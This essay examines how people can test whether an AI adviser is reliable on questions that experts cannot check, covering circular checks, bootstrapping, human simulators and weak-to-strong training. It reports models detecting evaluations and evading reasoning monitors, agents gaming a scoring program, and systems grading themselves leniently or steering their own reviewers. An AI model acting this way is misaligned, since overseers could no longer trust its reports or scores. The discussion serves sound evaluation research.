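Reviewers may side with the system because it is right or because it argues well, and either way they will record the experts as mistaken. In the example with 1,000 pamphlets, the system is right on 40 of the 80 disagreements. Suppose the reviewers accept all 40 of those answers, but its arguments also persuade them in half of the 40 cases where it is wrong. They will side with the system 60 times and with the panel 20 times. The system will then seem four percentage points more accurate than the panel, although the two are equally accurate.

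*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much a model's score can rise when the people it is compared with have seen its suggestions. Annotators applied 20 subjective labels to quotations, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided annotators, where 1 is a perfect score. For a label about trust and relationships in community organisations, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.28 against unaided annotators and 0.82 against those who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions may have helped some annotators notice things they would otherwise have missed, but nobody could tell that from the score.

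So an expert's change of mind shouldn't count as a correction until she can identify her mistake. The physicists could identify an error in their own calculations, and another physicist could confirm it without knowing what Astra had answered. A historian who gives up an attribution should likewise name the misread date or overlooked letter, and the archive should have someone who hasn't seen the system's argument check it. If she can say only that the system's case now seems more convincing, the archive should record the disagreement as unresolved.

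## When the check is circular

A check is circular when accepting its result requires already trusting the thing being tested. If a system marks its own answers and reports that 95% are right, someone who distrusts it has no reason to believe the figure. A check can also be weak without being circular. When a system repeats attributions from its training material, the match with published answers is weak evidence of reliability, because a match was likely whether or not the system was reliable. But even someone who completely distrusts the system can confirm the match by comparing the two sets of answers. The two faults need different repairs. Sealed questions would strengthen the weak check, but they would not fix the circular one as long as the system did the marking.

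### Popper's angry sea

Karl Popper combined these faults in an imaginary conversation. One speaker asks why the sea is so rough today, and the other says that Neptune is very angry. Asked for evidence, the second speaker points to the rough sea. Popper called this explanation "almost circular", because the only evidence for it is the thing it is meant to explain. He made the same complaint about ad hoc hypotheses in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant hypotheses that are introduced to deal with a particular difficulty and cannot be tested in any other way.

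Bamford (1989) replies in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* that there is no circle. An argument is circular if it uses two claims to support each other. Neptune's anger is supposed to explain the rough sea, and the rough sea is supposed to be evidence of his anger, but nobody uses the anger as evidence that the sea is rough, since both speakers can see that it is. Similarly, someone might explain broken china on the kitchen floor by Narelle's recent fit of anger, and nobody would suspect a circle. Bamford adds that if the speaker had given the correct explanation of the waves and pointed only to the waves as evidence, Popper would have had to call that almost circular too.

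Bamford seems right. The sea would look the same if the wind had raised the waves, so its roughness hardly favours the Neptune story. A circular explanation would instead be that the sea is rough because it is rough, which has plenty of evidence but doesn't explain anything.

The Tamil reading of the Indus seals has each fault to some degree. Readers can see from the Japanese reading, without trusting Claude, that the fit is weak evidence. But if they rely on Claude's assessment of which language fitted best, they are trusting its judgement of its own readings.

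### The gauge that vouches for itself

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) discusses arguments that rely on a source to show that the same source is reliable. Suppose somebody wants to show that sight is reliable, and collects cases in which people believed what they saw and were right. One person believed there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was, but somebody had to look to find that out. A camera wouldn't help, because somebody would have to look at the photograph. Nobody can establish the premises without relying on the senses, even though the conclusion that sight is reliable isn't one of them, as it would be in "p, therefore p".

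Alston thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that sight is reliable, they can be justified in believing the premises and can reason from there. But the argument can't convince someone who really doubts the source. Alston later admitted that this defence is less comforting than it sounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes him as saying that it is also open to crystal-ball gazers, who could use the record of their own gazing to show that gazing is reliable, if it is.

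The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrates the problem with Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. On Monday it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was correct. On Tuesday it reads "half", so she believes the tank is half full and notes that the gauge was correct again. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

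Her record would have been just as good with a broken gauge. Checking the gauge against a dipstick would test it. Suppose there are five possible readings, a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one points at random and so agrees 20% of the time. Three agreements would multiply the odds that the gauge works by (0.95/0.2)³, or about 107, whereas her ten notes don't change the odds.

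Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls Roxanne's procedure a no-lose investigation. She knows before she starts that she will find no evidence against the gauge. Yet if the procedure were legitimate and the gauge worked, she would end up justified in believing that it works. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king will hear about conquests either way, so hearing about them shouldn't make him any surer that the jester is a ladies' man.

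Using a source in its own test isn't always as useless as this. The physicist who calculated the wavelength of sodium light from one experiment and used it to predict the result of another relied on the wave theory both times, but the second experiment could have contradicted her prediction. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) oppose a blanket ban on such reasoning and argue that fairly modest restrictions would be enough to answer the objection raised by cases like Roxanne's. Roxanne might notice the gauge jumping from empty to full while the car stood in the garage, though Titelbaum rules this out by having her brother drive or refill the car every day. Checking a source against itself can reveal erratic errors in this way, but it would not catch a gauge that always reads a quarter too high.

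### When the system helps with its own evaluation

Suppose the archive with the anonymous pamphlets asks the system to recommend five specialists to review the system's attributions. Forty people have published on these pamphlets, and ten of them treat spelling as the best guide to authorship, as the system does. The system recommends the five scholars whose work it rates most highly, and four of them come from those ten. A random draw would include at least four of the ten only about 1% of the time. The panel then approves most of the attributions, but its approval depends on how the system rated the experts, so hiding the source of the attributions from the panel wouldn't help.

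The archive can break this loop by drawing the panel at random from all forty before the system answers anything. It should also avoid gradually dropping specialists as unreliable because they often disagree with the system, which is a slower version of the same mistake. Scientists do judge their colleagues this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration, in which a scientist uses her own opinions on a subject to decide how much authority a colleague deserves. That may be sensible, but she can't then count the colleague's agreement as a test of those opinions.

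The system could also influence the result by drafting the marking guide. If the guide gives marks for discussing spelling, paper and printer's ornaments, and the system always discusses them, its answers may get nine marks out of ten while naming the wrong author. This can happen even if the markers are completely independent. To prevent it, the archive should write the guide itself before seeing any answers, and give no marks to an answer that names the wrong author.

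*Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) shows that the choice of standard can matter a great deal, using a project that repeated published psychology experiments. The teams that repeated the experiments judged that 39% of the original results had held up. When the project combined the original and new data, 68% of the studies had a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Researchers later trained models on the teams' verdicts and presented the models as tools for predicting whether a finding will replicate. Lee argues that we shouldn't expect these models to be reliable by the combined-data standard. Here, people rather than the models supplied the verdicts. But a system that could influence the choice of standard could raise its score without improving its answers.

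The most obvious loop is for the system to mark its own answers. Suppose it is right about 60 pamphlets out of 100. It passes all 60 right answers, but it also passes 30 of the 40 wrong ones, because the reasoning that misled it the first time still looks convincing. It reports a score of 90%. The archive can break the loop by having someone mark the answers from the publishers' account books. If it has account books for only some of the pamphlets, it can use those to measure how lenient the system is and correct the score:

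true accuracy = (reported score − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of right answers that the system passes, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If t is 100% and f is 75%, a reported score of 90% means an accuracy of 60%. The archive has to estimate f from the system's own mistakes, because the system may spot planted errors much more easily. If it passed only 20% of the planted errors and the archive used that figure for f, the formula would give an accuracy of 87.5%.

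Having another company's model do the marking may not solve the problem. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines Raymond visiting an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him, although a knave would also say yes. Barnett argues that Raymond shouldn't have trusted the stranger on any subject, including himself, without some reason to think he was a knight. If that is right, an untested model is no better placed to mark another system's answers than its own, and the archive needs to measure the second model's leniency too.

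### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

These repairs work only if the archive can identify the specialists. Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. Other statements are exoteric, meaning that a novice may be able to check them, now or later. An astronomer's calculations are esoteric, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

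Goldman lists evidence a novice might use to judge experts, including their arguments, credentials, interests, past record and the opinions of other experts. Some of this evidence itself depends on agreement within the field. Goldman treats a doctorate as a form of agreement because it shows that established experts were satisfied that the candidate had mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A large number of supporters is not always strong evidence either, since a guru's followers will believe whatever the guru believes.

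A novice who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never manages to. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise, because quick, smooth replies may come from practice in debating. His warning matters even more for language models, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection in seconds, whether or not the objection is sound.

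The most useful evidence is often a track record on questions that outsiders can check, but some fields may not have such questions. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that this is a problem for moral expertise. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather without knowing any meteorology, but to find out whether someone's moral judgements are usually true, we would have to rely on other moral judgements.

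The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if outsiders can't test for expertise in it, either directly or through a connected field. He doesn't think this makes finding an expert impossible, but he warns of a "runaway echo chamber", in which people with poor judgement choose advisers who share their mistakes and then reinforce them. Someone who tries several AI models on moral questions may well prefer the one whose answers seem wisest to her, which will often be the one that agrees with her. If she then asks it what to read and whom to trust, her views could get steadily worse while everything she consults confirms them.

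### Partial checks

Few fields are completely cut off. Nobody can check whether Dee's book is nonsense, but an investigator could commission similar texts, some enciphered by sixteenth-century methods and some made of invented syllables, and see whether Astra can tell them apart. How much a good result would support its verdict on Dee depends on how similar the cases are. Suppose that if Astra is reliable on the commissioned texts, there is a 70% chance that it is reliable on Dee's book, and that if it isn't, the chance is 20%. If the test makes us 90% sure that it is reliable on the commissioned texts, the probability for Dee's book is

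0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

More commissioned texts could never raise this above 70%. To go further, the investigator would have to make the texts more like Dee's.

Moral arguments can also depend on claims that can be tested. A case for shorter prison sentences, for example, may depend on how often former prisoners reoffend, which researchers can measure. A system that gets such facts wrong deserves less trust about the moral conclusion. Getting them right is only modest evidence in its favour, since someone can know all the facts about prisons and still be wrong about what prisoners deserve.

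One can also compare the system's answers with what experts come to believe later. Suppose specialists ordinarily abandon one attribution in ten over a decade. The archive seals 50 answers in which the system rejects the accepted author, and ten years later the specialists have abandoned 20 of those 50 attributions in favour of the system's candidates. The system clearly anticipated something, but it may only have been a change in scholarly fashion, so the archive should count separately the cases in which specialists changed their minds because of a new document. If the specialists have been consulting the same system in the meantime, they may agree with it because it influenced them.

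Investigators can check a system's reasons for consistency, as well as its answers. They should collect the reasons in separate sessions, so that the system can't adjust one answer to suit another. If it relies on spelling to attribute one pamphlet but dismisses spelling as the printer's work in another, it should be able to explain the difference. But consistency is only weak evidence of truth. Roxanne's belief that her gauge works is consistent with everything she believes about her tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from the philosopher James Van Cleve, who argues that Roxanne can reach her conclusion just as easily if coherence is the source of justification.

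### Do the experts need checking too?

If nobody has checked the experts, it isn't obvious why an AI system's agreement with them should count for anything. If expert judgement doesn't need outside support, perhaps the system's judgement doesn't either. If expert judgement does need outside support and has none, the system can't gain that support by agreeing with the experts.

This is a case of an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. If we must show that a source is reliable before we trust it, we need a second source to show this, then a third to show that the second is reliable, and so on. If we can trust a source without first showing that it is reliable, it is hard to say what Roxanne did wrong. The philosopher Stewart Cohen has argued that any theory of knowledge that allows this makes it too easy to learn that a source is reliable.

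There are also practical reasons to want support for expert judgement. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

One answer to the dilemma is that trust is the default. Goldman discusses Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept what someone tells her unless she has stronger reasons not to. On this view, experts don't need to prove themselves first, and perhaps AI systems don't either. But we can lose this trust quickly. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a man describe the passing traffic, and then opening his eyes to find that the man is blindfolded. We should lose trust in a system's agreement in a similar way if we learn that it was trained on the opinions it now confirms, or trained to please its users. Default trust also doesn't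 help when the system and an expert disagree, because it applies equally to both.

Alston offered a different defence, that it is rational in practice to keep relying on sources such as perception and memory because we can't investigate anything without them. This doesn't extend to AI systems, which historians managed without until recently, and it doesn't obviously extend to palaeographers either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a sceptic could agree that relying on our senses is practical and still deny that this makes our beliefs any more likely to be true, and Alston later gave up the argument.

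In many fields, experts' judgments do have some outside support. Signed drafts, account books and scientific dating sometimes confirm or refute what historians have said, and a historian who has done well in such cases has earned some trust in others. An AI system can earn trust in the same way. Asking for its record holds it to the same standard as the historians, so if its record turns out to be better than theirs, it deserves more trust. This helps much less in ethics, where there are few such cases.

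Two unchecked sources can also support each other. Suppose a specialist and a system each have a 50% chance of being reliable, meaning always right, and otherwise guess at random from 100 names. If they work independently and name the same author, the probability that both are reliable rises from 25% to about 97%, because two guessers, or one guesser and one reliable judge, would rarely agree. This reasoning isn't circular, because we can see that they agree without trusting either of them.

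The result depends heavily on how independent the system is of the specialist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system copied the specialist. Their agreement then raises the probability that the specialist is reliable only from 50% to about 60%, and lowers the probability that the system has a reliable method of its own from 25% to about 20%. A language model that learned about morality from human writing is an extreme case, so its agreement with moral philosophers gives us little reason to become more confident in the model or the philosophers.

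## How far to trust an adviser that may exceed every expert

An AI system's record on questions people can check is a good reason to trust it on similar questions, but a much weaker reason to trust it on questions nobody can check. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations right, including some that specialists had got wrong. A physicist could reasonably trust its next calculation of that kind without redoing it, but she has much less reason to trust its opinion on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

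The argument assumes that whatever made the system right on the checked questions also applies to the unchecked ones, and that the system behaves the same way when people rely on it as it did when they tested it.

### What a good record leaves open

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that success on test data can't by itself justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on a test but behave very differently on other data. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that no test set includes most of them. Scientists can rarely examine how a large network represents its subject, as they often can with an ordinary model.

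Duede's worry seems too strong when the questions people care about resemble the tested ones. If an archive draws 200 pamphlets at random from its shelves and a system attributes 190 of them correctly, the archive can expect it to be right about 95% of the time on the rest, whether or not anyone understands the network. But when answers can't be checked, nobody can measure accuracy this way, so the worry applies in full.

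Testing more pamphlets doesn't help much with this. A thousand pamphlets would measure the system's accuracy on pamphlets very precisely, but they say little about whether its skill carries over to other kinds of question. For that, the number of fields matters more. Suppose the skill has carried over to all n fields where somebody tried it, and we had no idea beforehand how often this happens. By a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the probability that it carries over to the next field is

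(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is 67% after one field and 91% after nine. These figures are probably too high for an uncheckable field, because the rule treats the next field as drawn from the same pool as the others, and whatever makes a field hard to check may also make it hard to learn.

A very able system can also be poor at recognising what it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so the comparison isn't exact,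 but the differences are large.

Guessing does the most harm on hard questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, and declines to answer the others. About 24 of its answers are wrong, or 28% of those it gives. If it knows only 20 and guesses wrongly at the same rate, about 70% of its answers are wrong. For a model that also knows 20 but guesses wrongly on only 4% of the rest, the figure is about 14%. A user who has only seen the model answer easy questions could badly underestimate how often it is wrong on hard ones.

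A system may also behave differently in use than it does in tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This doesn't show that the model gives worse historical or philosophical advice when it detects no test. But if a system can detect a test, its score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

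### Learning what a judge would accept

In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when the people asking can't check, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system trained on human feedback could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the judge's limited evidence.

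*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a developer trains a system on the labels. If every label is right, a system that works out whether the code is correct and a system that works out what the engineer would say will both score perfectly. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people would most want the system's help.

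Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, any system that always earns the best possible score must be a simulator, because an honest system would lose marks wherever the judge was wrong. They also prove that if the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training can still produce a simulator, unless the training method favours honest systems over others that earn the same score.

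The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Reporting whether code works may be simpler than modelling everything an engineer would overlook, in which case training would tend to produce the honest system. But a language model's training data includes a great deal about what people believe and the mistakes they make, so modelling the judge may not be difficult.

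A system that contradicts the specialists may still be simulating them. It would not contradict them if it had only learned to repeat their existing opinions. But a judge usually gives feedback after reading an answer, so a system can also learn to give surprising answers with arguments that persuade her.

Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* explains why this is especially troubling in philosophy. When image generators drew hands with six fingers, anybody could see the mistake, and developers could photograph as many real hands as they needed. People are much slower to recognise good philosophy, and they can't easily produce more of it to train on. One commenter replied that philosophy which merely looks good is a special case of the human simulator and doesn't need separate study. The commenter may be right about the cause, but the problem is harder to fix in philosophy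 because there are so few true labels to expose a simulator with.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study the problem by experiment. They let a small language model stand in for the human judge and a large one for the system that exceeds it. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure is

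share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the score the large model gets when trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that perfectly imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

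On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as the much weaker GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. The students did much worse at judging which chatbot replies people would prefer. So a student can learn the task instead of the teacher's mistakes, but how well depends on the task.

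Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future systems will probably have learned a great deal about how people judge things, whereas GPT-4 may not have learned beforehand what mistakes a small model makes. GPT-4 may therefore have been less likely to imitate its teacher than future systems will be to imitate people.

In 2026, AI agents improved on the method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task of comparing chat replies. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days.

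The researchers then tested the agents' methods on tasks that had not been used to choose them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

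These later figures are better evidence about uncheckable questions than the 97% is. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a program that held the correct answers, and nobody has such a program for an uncheckable question. Some agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but only because they could inspect the methods.

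In one experiment, Harris and colleagues tried telling a model about the judge's faults. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the training partly rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Each training example included a label for how easily the judge could be swayed. After training, the researchers told the model that the judge couldn't be swayed at all. It was then right 74% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained without labels, though three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect.

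The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. For about half the range of labels used in training, a correct verdict already earned more than a false agreement, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. Whoever writes the labels also has to know how the judge goes wrong. Historians may know that they tend to favour famous authors, but they can't write a label for a mistake that none of them has noticed. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews related work that also gives reason for caution. Students with weak teachers still do worse than those trained on correct answers, and a teacher's confident mistakes do much more damage when the questions change.

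### Shulman's plan

In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed using checkable questions to choose rules for reasoning. People would write down candidate rules, such as fixing a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether an argument would seem as good if it favoured the other political party. AI systems would follow different sets of rules on questions with known answers, and people would keep the set that did best. Next they would train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until the deception failed. Finally, they would apply the rules to questions that nobody can check.

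Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a huge one could contain the answers to the test questions. His example of a rule that already works is that some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. He says only about half the studies in leading journals may replicate, while those accepted this way replicate about as often as their statistics imply.

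To test the rules on harder questions, Shulman suggests asking whether a system with only the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics. But he points out that there is only one history to learn from. If developers train the system on the answer about quantum mechanics, they also give it a strong hint about nuclear weapons, so forecasting nuclear weapons is no longer a fair test.

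In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which several superintelligent systems differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, simplicity and fit with the data, and people trust whichever does best in checkable fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan for philosophy, and admits that good reasoning in checkable fields may differ from good reasoning elsewhere, but finds it hard to see what could give more assurance.

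A commenter at Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, replied that besides extrapolating from a record, people can ask whether a system's rules seem plausible in themselves and adjust for known differences between the fields. This is a good reply, but the people judging plausibility would be the same people whose judgement the plan was meant to improve.

The plan seems strongest for questions that are hard because the evidence is scattered or people have a motive to misread it. The rules that make a forecaster accurate would probably also help her weigh the evidence about Dee's book. The plan is weaker in ethics. Suppose one system gives great weight to the intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, and another gives more weight to a simple principle of saving the most lives. Both could do equally well at physics and forecasting, so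 their records wouldn't show which was right about the bridge.

As with the thousand financial advisers, the highest score among many sets of rules will probably be partly due to luck, so people need to test the top-scoring set on new questions to find out how good it is.

### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan in which human philosophers assess AI systems, and developers use the assessments to train systems that are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems assess the next generation, which assesses the one after that. The assessors grade the quality of the reasoning rather than agreement with their own conclusions.

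The plan depends on people being able to recognise better work than they can produce. Most philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good, though few could have written it. Another commenter at Forethought doubted that people have this ability in general. People seem able to recognise clarity, originality and skill in answering objections, but it is less clear that they can recognise a true conclusion that their own best reasoning would reject. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case the ladder could produce ever better defenders of both views without showing which is right.

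Mistakes can also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing a successor that is better at finding the truth, and not just more persuasive, the chance that all ten generations succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After the first few generations, people might be unable to tell where the process went wrong. If the only evidence for each generation is the approval of the one before, the process comes close to bootstrapping, which means using a source to establish its own reliability.

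Independent checks would make the ladder safer. At each generation, people could test the new system on sealed questions in fields where the answers will become known, and stop if it does worse than the old one. This would catch a general decline in reasoning, but not a decline confined to ethics.

### Convergence among systems

Shulman points out that scientists of many religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions have incompatible creation stories. He expects something similar from AI. If computer scientists on the left and the right each train a system to forecast accurately, and both systems give the same answer to a disputed question, people on either side have a reason to believe it. The agreement would be especially good evidence if the people who trained one of the systems disliked the answer.

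Having political opponents train separate systems is a good defence against deliberate bias, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both sides share. If opponents had each trained a system on the medical books of 1840, both systems would probably have given bad air as the cause of cholera. Today's models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

The work on weak teachers shows that agents can agree simply because they are alike. When the researchers didn't give the nine copies of Claude different starting points, all of them quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than the agents with different starting points. So their agreement wasn't evidence that they had found the best method.

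Disagreement between AI systems is easier to interpret than agreement, because it shows that at least one system is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two systems are each right 95% of the time on checkable questions, but give different answers to 40% of a set of uncheckable yes-or-no questions. Exactly one system is right on each question where they disagree, so their average accuracy on the set can't be higher than 60% + 20%, or 80%. At least one of them must therefore be less accurate on these questions than on the checkable ones.

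### What people would endorse on reflection

The plans so far assume that there is a truth for the systems to find. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts this holds for all of philosophy, especially ethics. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral ideas to a new case, but we still care how somebody does it. He therefore wants AI systems to do the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection.

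Carlsmith thinks sufficiently advanced systems will be capable of this, since they will know how people reason. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. That disposition may be especially hard to ensure in ethics, because nobody can check ethical judgements the way they can check forecasts. McGrath raised the same problem about moral expertise.

His main example is manipulation. An AI adviser may know that a person will say yes to a question worded one way and no to the same question worded another way. It can't settle which wording is fair by asking the person, because it would have to choose how to word that question too. So people need the adviser to apply their idea of manipulation properly in cases they couldn't judge themselves.

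This aim differs from building a human simulator, because what people would endorse on reflection can be very different from what they accept now. A simulator exploits what the judge has overlooked, while Carlsmith wants answers she would still accept after learning what she had missed. The difference is hard to test, because nobody can observe what a person would think after ideal reflection. If the judge reflects with the adviser's help and ends up agreeing with it, that help may have caused her to agree.

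Carlsmith acknowledges that people might endorse different views even after reflection, which leaves the question of whose reflection should count. People who believe in objective moral truth can also object that everyone might reflect carefully and still be wrong. And aiming for what people would endorse on reflection doesn't help with ordinary facts, such as whether Defoe wrote a pamphlet, because these don't depend on what historians would endorse, however long they reflect.

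### Testing the transfer

Before relying on a system for uncheckable questions, people can at least test whether its skill carries over to a checkable field they didn't use to choose it. Suppose an archive wants advice on whether unsigned literary drafts are in an author's own hand or a later copyist's. It can choose the system, the prompt and any rules of reasoning by how well they work for attributing and dating pamphlets. It should then test this setup once in another field, such as identifying the copyists of old manuscripts, where unpublished payment records give the answers. If the archive changes any part of this setup after seeing the score, it needs a new field for the next test.

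The held-out field should resemble the uncheckable one as closely as possible, and it should include cases that the specialists got wrong. Suppose the payment records cover 100 manuscripts and contradict the specialists on ten of them. The system is right on 88 of the other 90 and on seven of the ten, so it scores 95%. A system that said what specialists would accept might score 90%, which doesn't look very different. But if a system that finds the truth is right on 80% of the cases that fool specialists, and a simulator is right on only 20%, then seven right and three wrong has a likelihood ratio of

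(0.8 / 0.2)^7 × (0.2 / 0.8)^3 = 256

in favour of the system that finds the truth. The ten cases provide nearly all of the evidence, so the archive should look for as many of them as it can.

The archive can make the test harder to recognise by mixing these questions into ordinary work over several months, in the wording its staff normally use. It can also give the system some questions labelled as a test. If the system does noticeably better on those, the archive should rely on its score on the unlabelled questions.

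Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes how forecasting could test, in stages, whether methods that work on short-term questions also work on longer-term ones. There are enough questions about tomorrow's news to train a system on directly. Questions about the next year are scarcer, but people can use them to learn which kinds of argument tend to succeed. For events further away, people have to apply what they learned from the shorter forecasts, so the lessons should be ones they can understand, such as that arguments from analogy work badly in some field. If a 100,000-word prompt gives good forecasts and nobody knows why, nobody can judge whether it will also work for forecasts twenty years ahead.

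The same essay recommends telling a system to mislead its users as subtly as it can, to see whether they notice. If users often accept its bad forecasts, they can't count on noticing when a system misleads them without being told to. An archive could run this test with the copyists, where it knows the answers.

### One decision with numbers

How much we need to trust an adviser before acting on its advice depends on what happens if the advice is wrong. Carlsmith observes that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and usually recover, and that the worst mistakes are those that lead permanently in the wrong direction. Similarly, an archive can correct a catalogue entry but can't recover a rotted manuscript.

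Suppose the archive holds a set of water-damaged drafts, and the system advises that a copyist made them. The drafts will be lost unless the archive spends $10,000 to treat them. The archive values the author's own drafts at $200,000 and a copy at nothing.

The system was right about 95% of the copyists in the held-out test. The archive thinks there is a 70% chance that this accuracy carries over to the drafts, and that otherwise the system is right 60% of the time. The probability that its advice is right is then

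0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845

That is enough for a catalogue entry saying "probably a copy", which the archive can change later. It isn't enough for letting the drafts rot. The expected loss would be 15.5% of $200,000, or $31,000, which is three times the cost of treatment. In general, treatment is worthwhile unless the probability that the advice is right is above

1 − (cost of treatment / loss if the advice is wrong)

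which here is 95%. Even if the archive were certain that the test result carried over, it would only just reach that level.

The archive can ask the system for a reason that others can check. Suppose it replies that the drafts repeat misprints found only in the second printed edition, which suggests that somebody copied them from the book. A specialist can compare the texts for $500. If the drafts are copies, she has perhaps an 80% chance of finding the misprints. If they are the author's own, the chance is about 5%, since the printer might have taken a few odd spellings from the drafts.

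Finding the misprints would raise the probability that the drafts are copies from 84.5% to about 99%. The expected loss from leaving them untreated would fall to about $2,300, so the archive could reasonably skip treatment. If she didn't find them, the probability would fall to about 53%, and the archive should pay for treatment. Checking first would cost about $5,200 on average, including the specialist's fee, compared with $10,000 for treating the drafts straight away and $31,000 for following the advice without checking.

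This calculation assumes that the system didn't search many features of the drafts for one that would convince a specialist. If it did, it might find an equally convincing feature in 40% of genuine drafts, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 2. The probability that the drafts are copies would be only about 92% after a successful check, so the archive should pay to save them. The archive can reduce this risk by asking a specialist to choose the features to compare before she sees the system's reasons.
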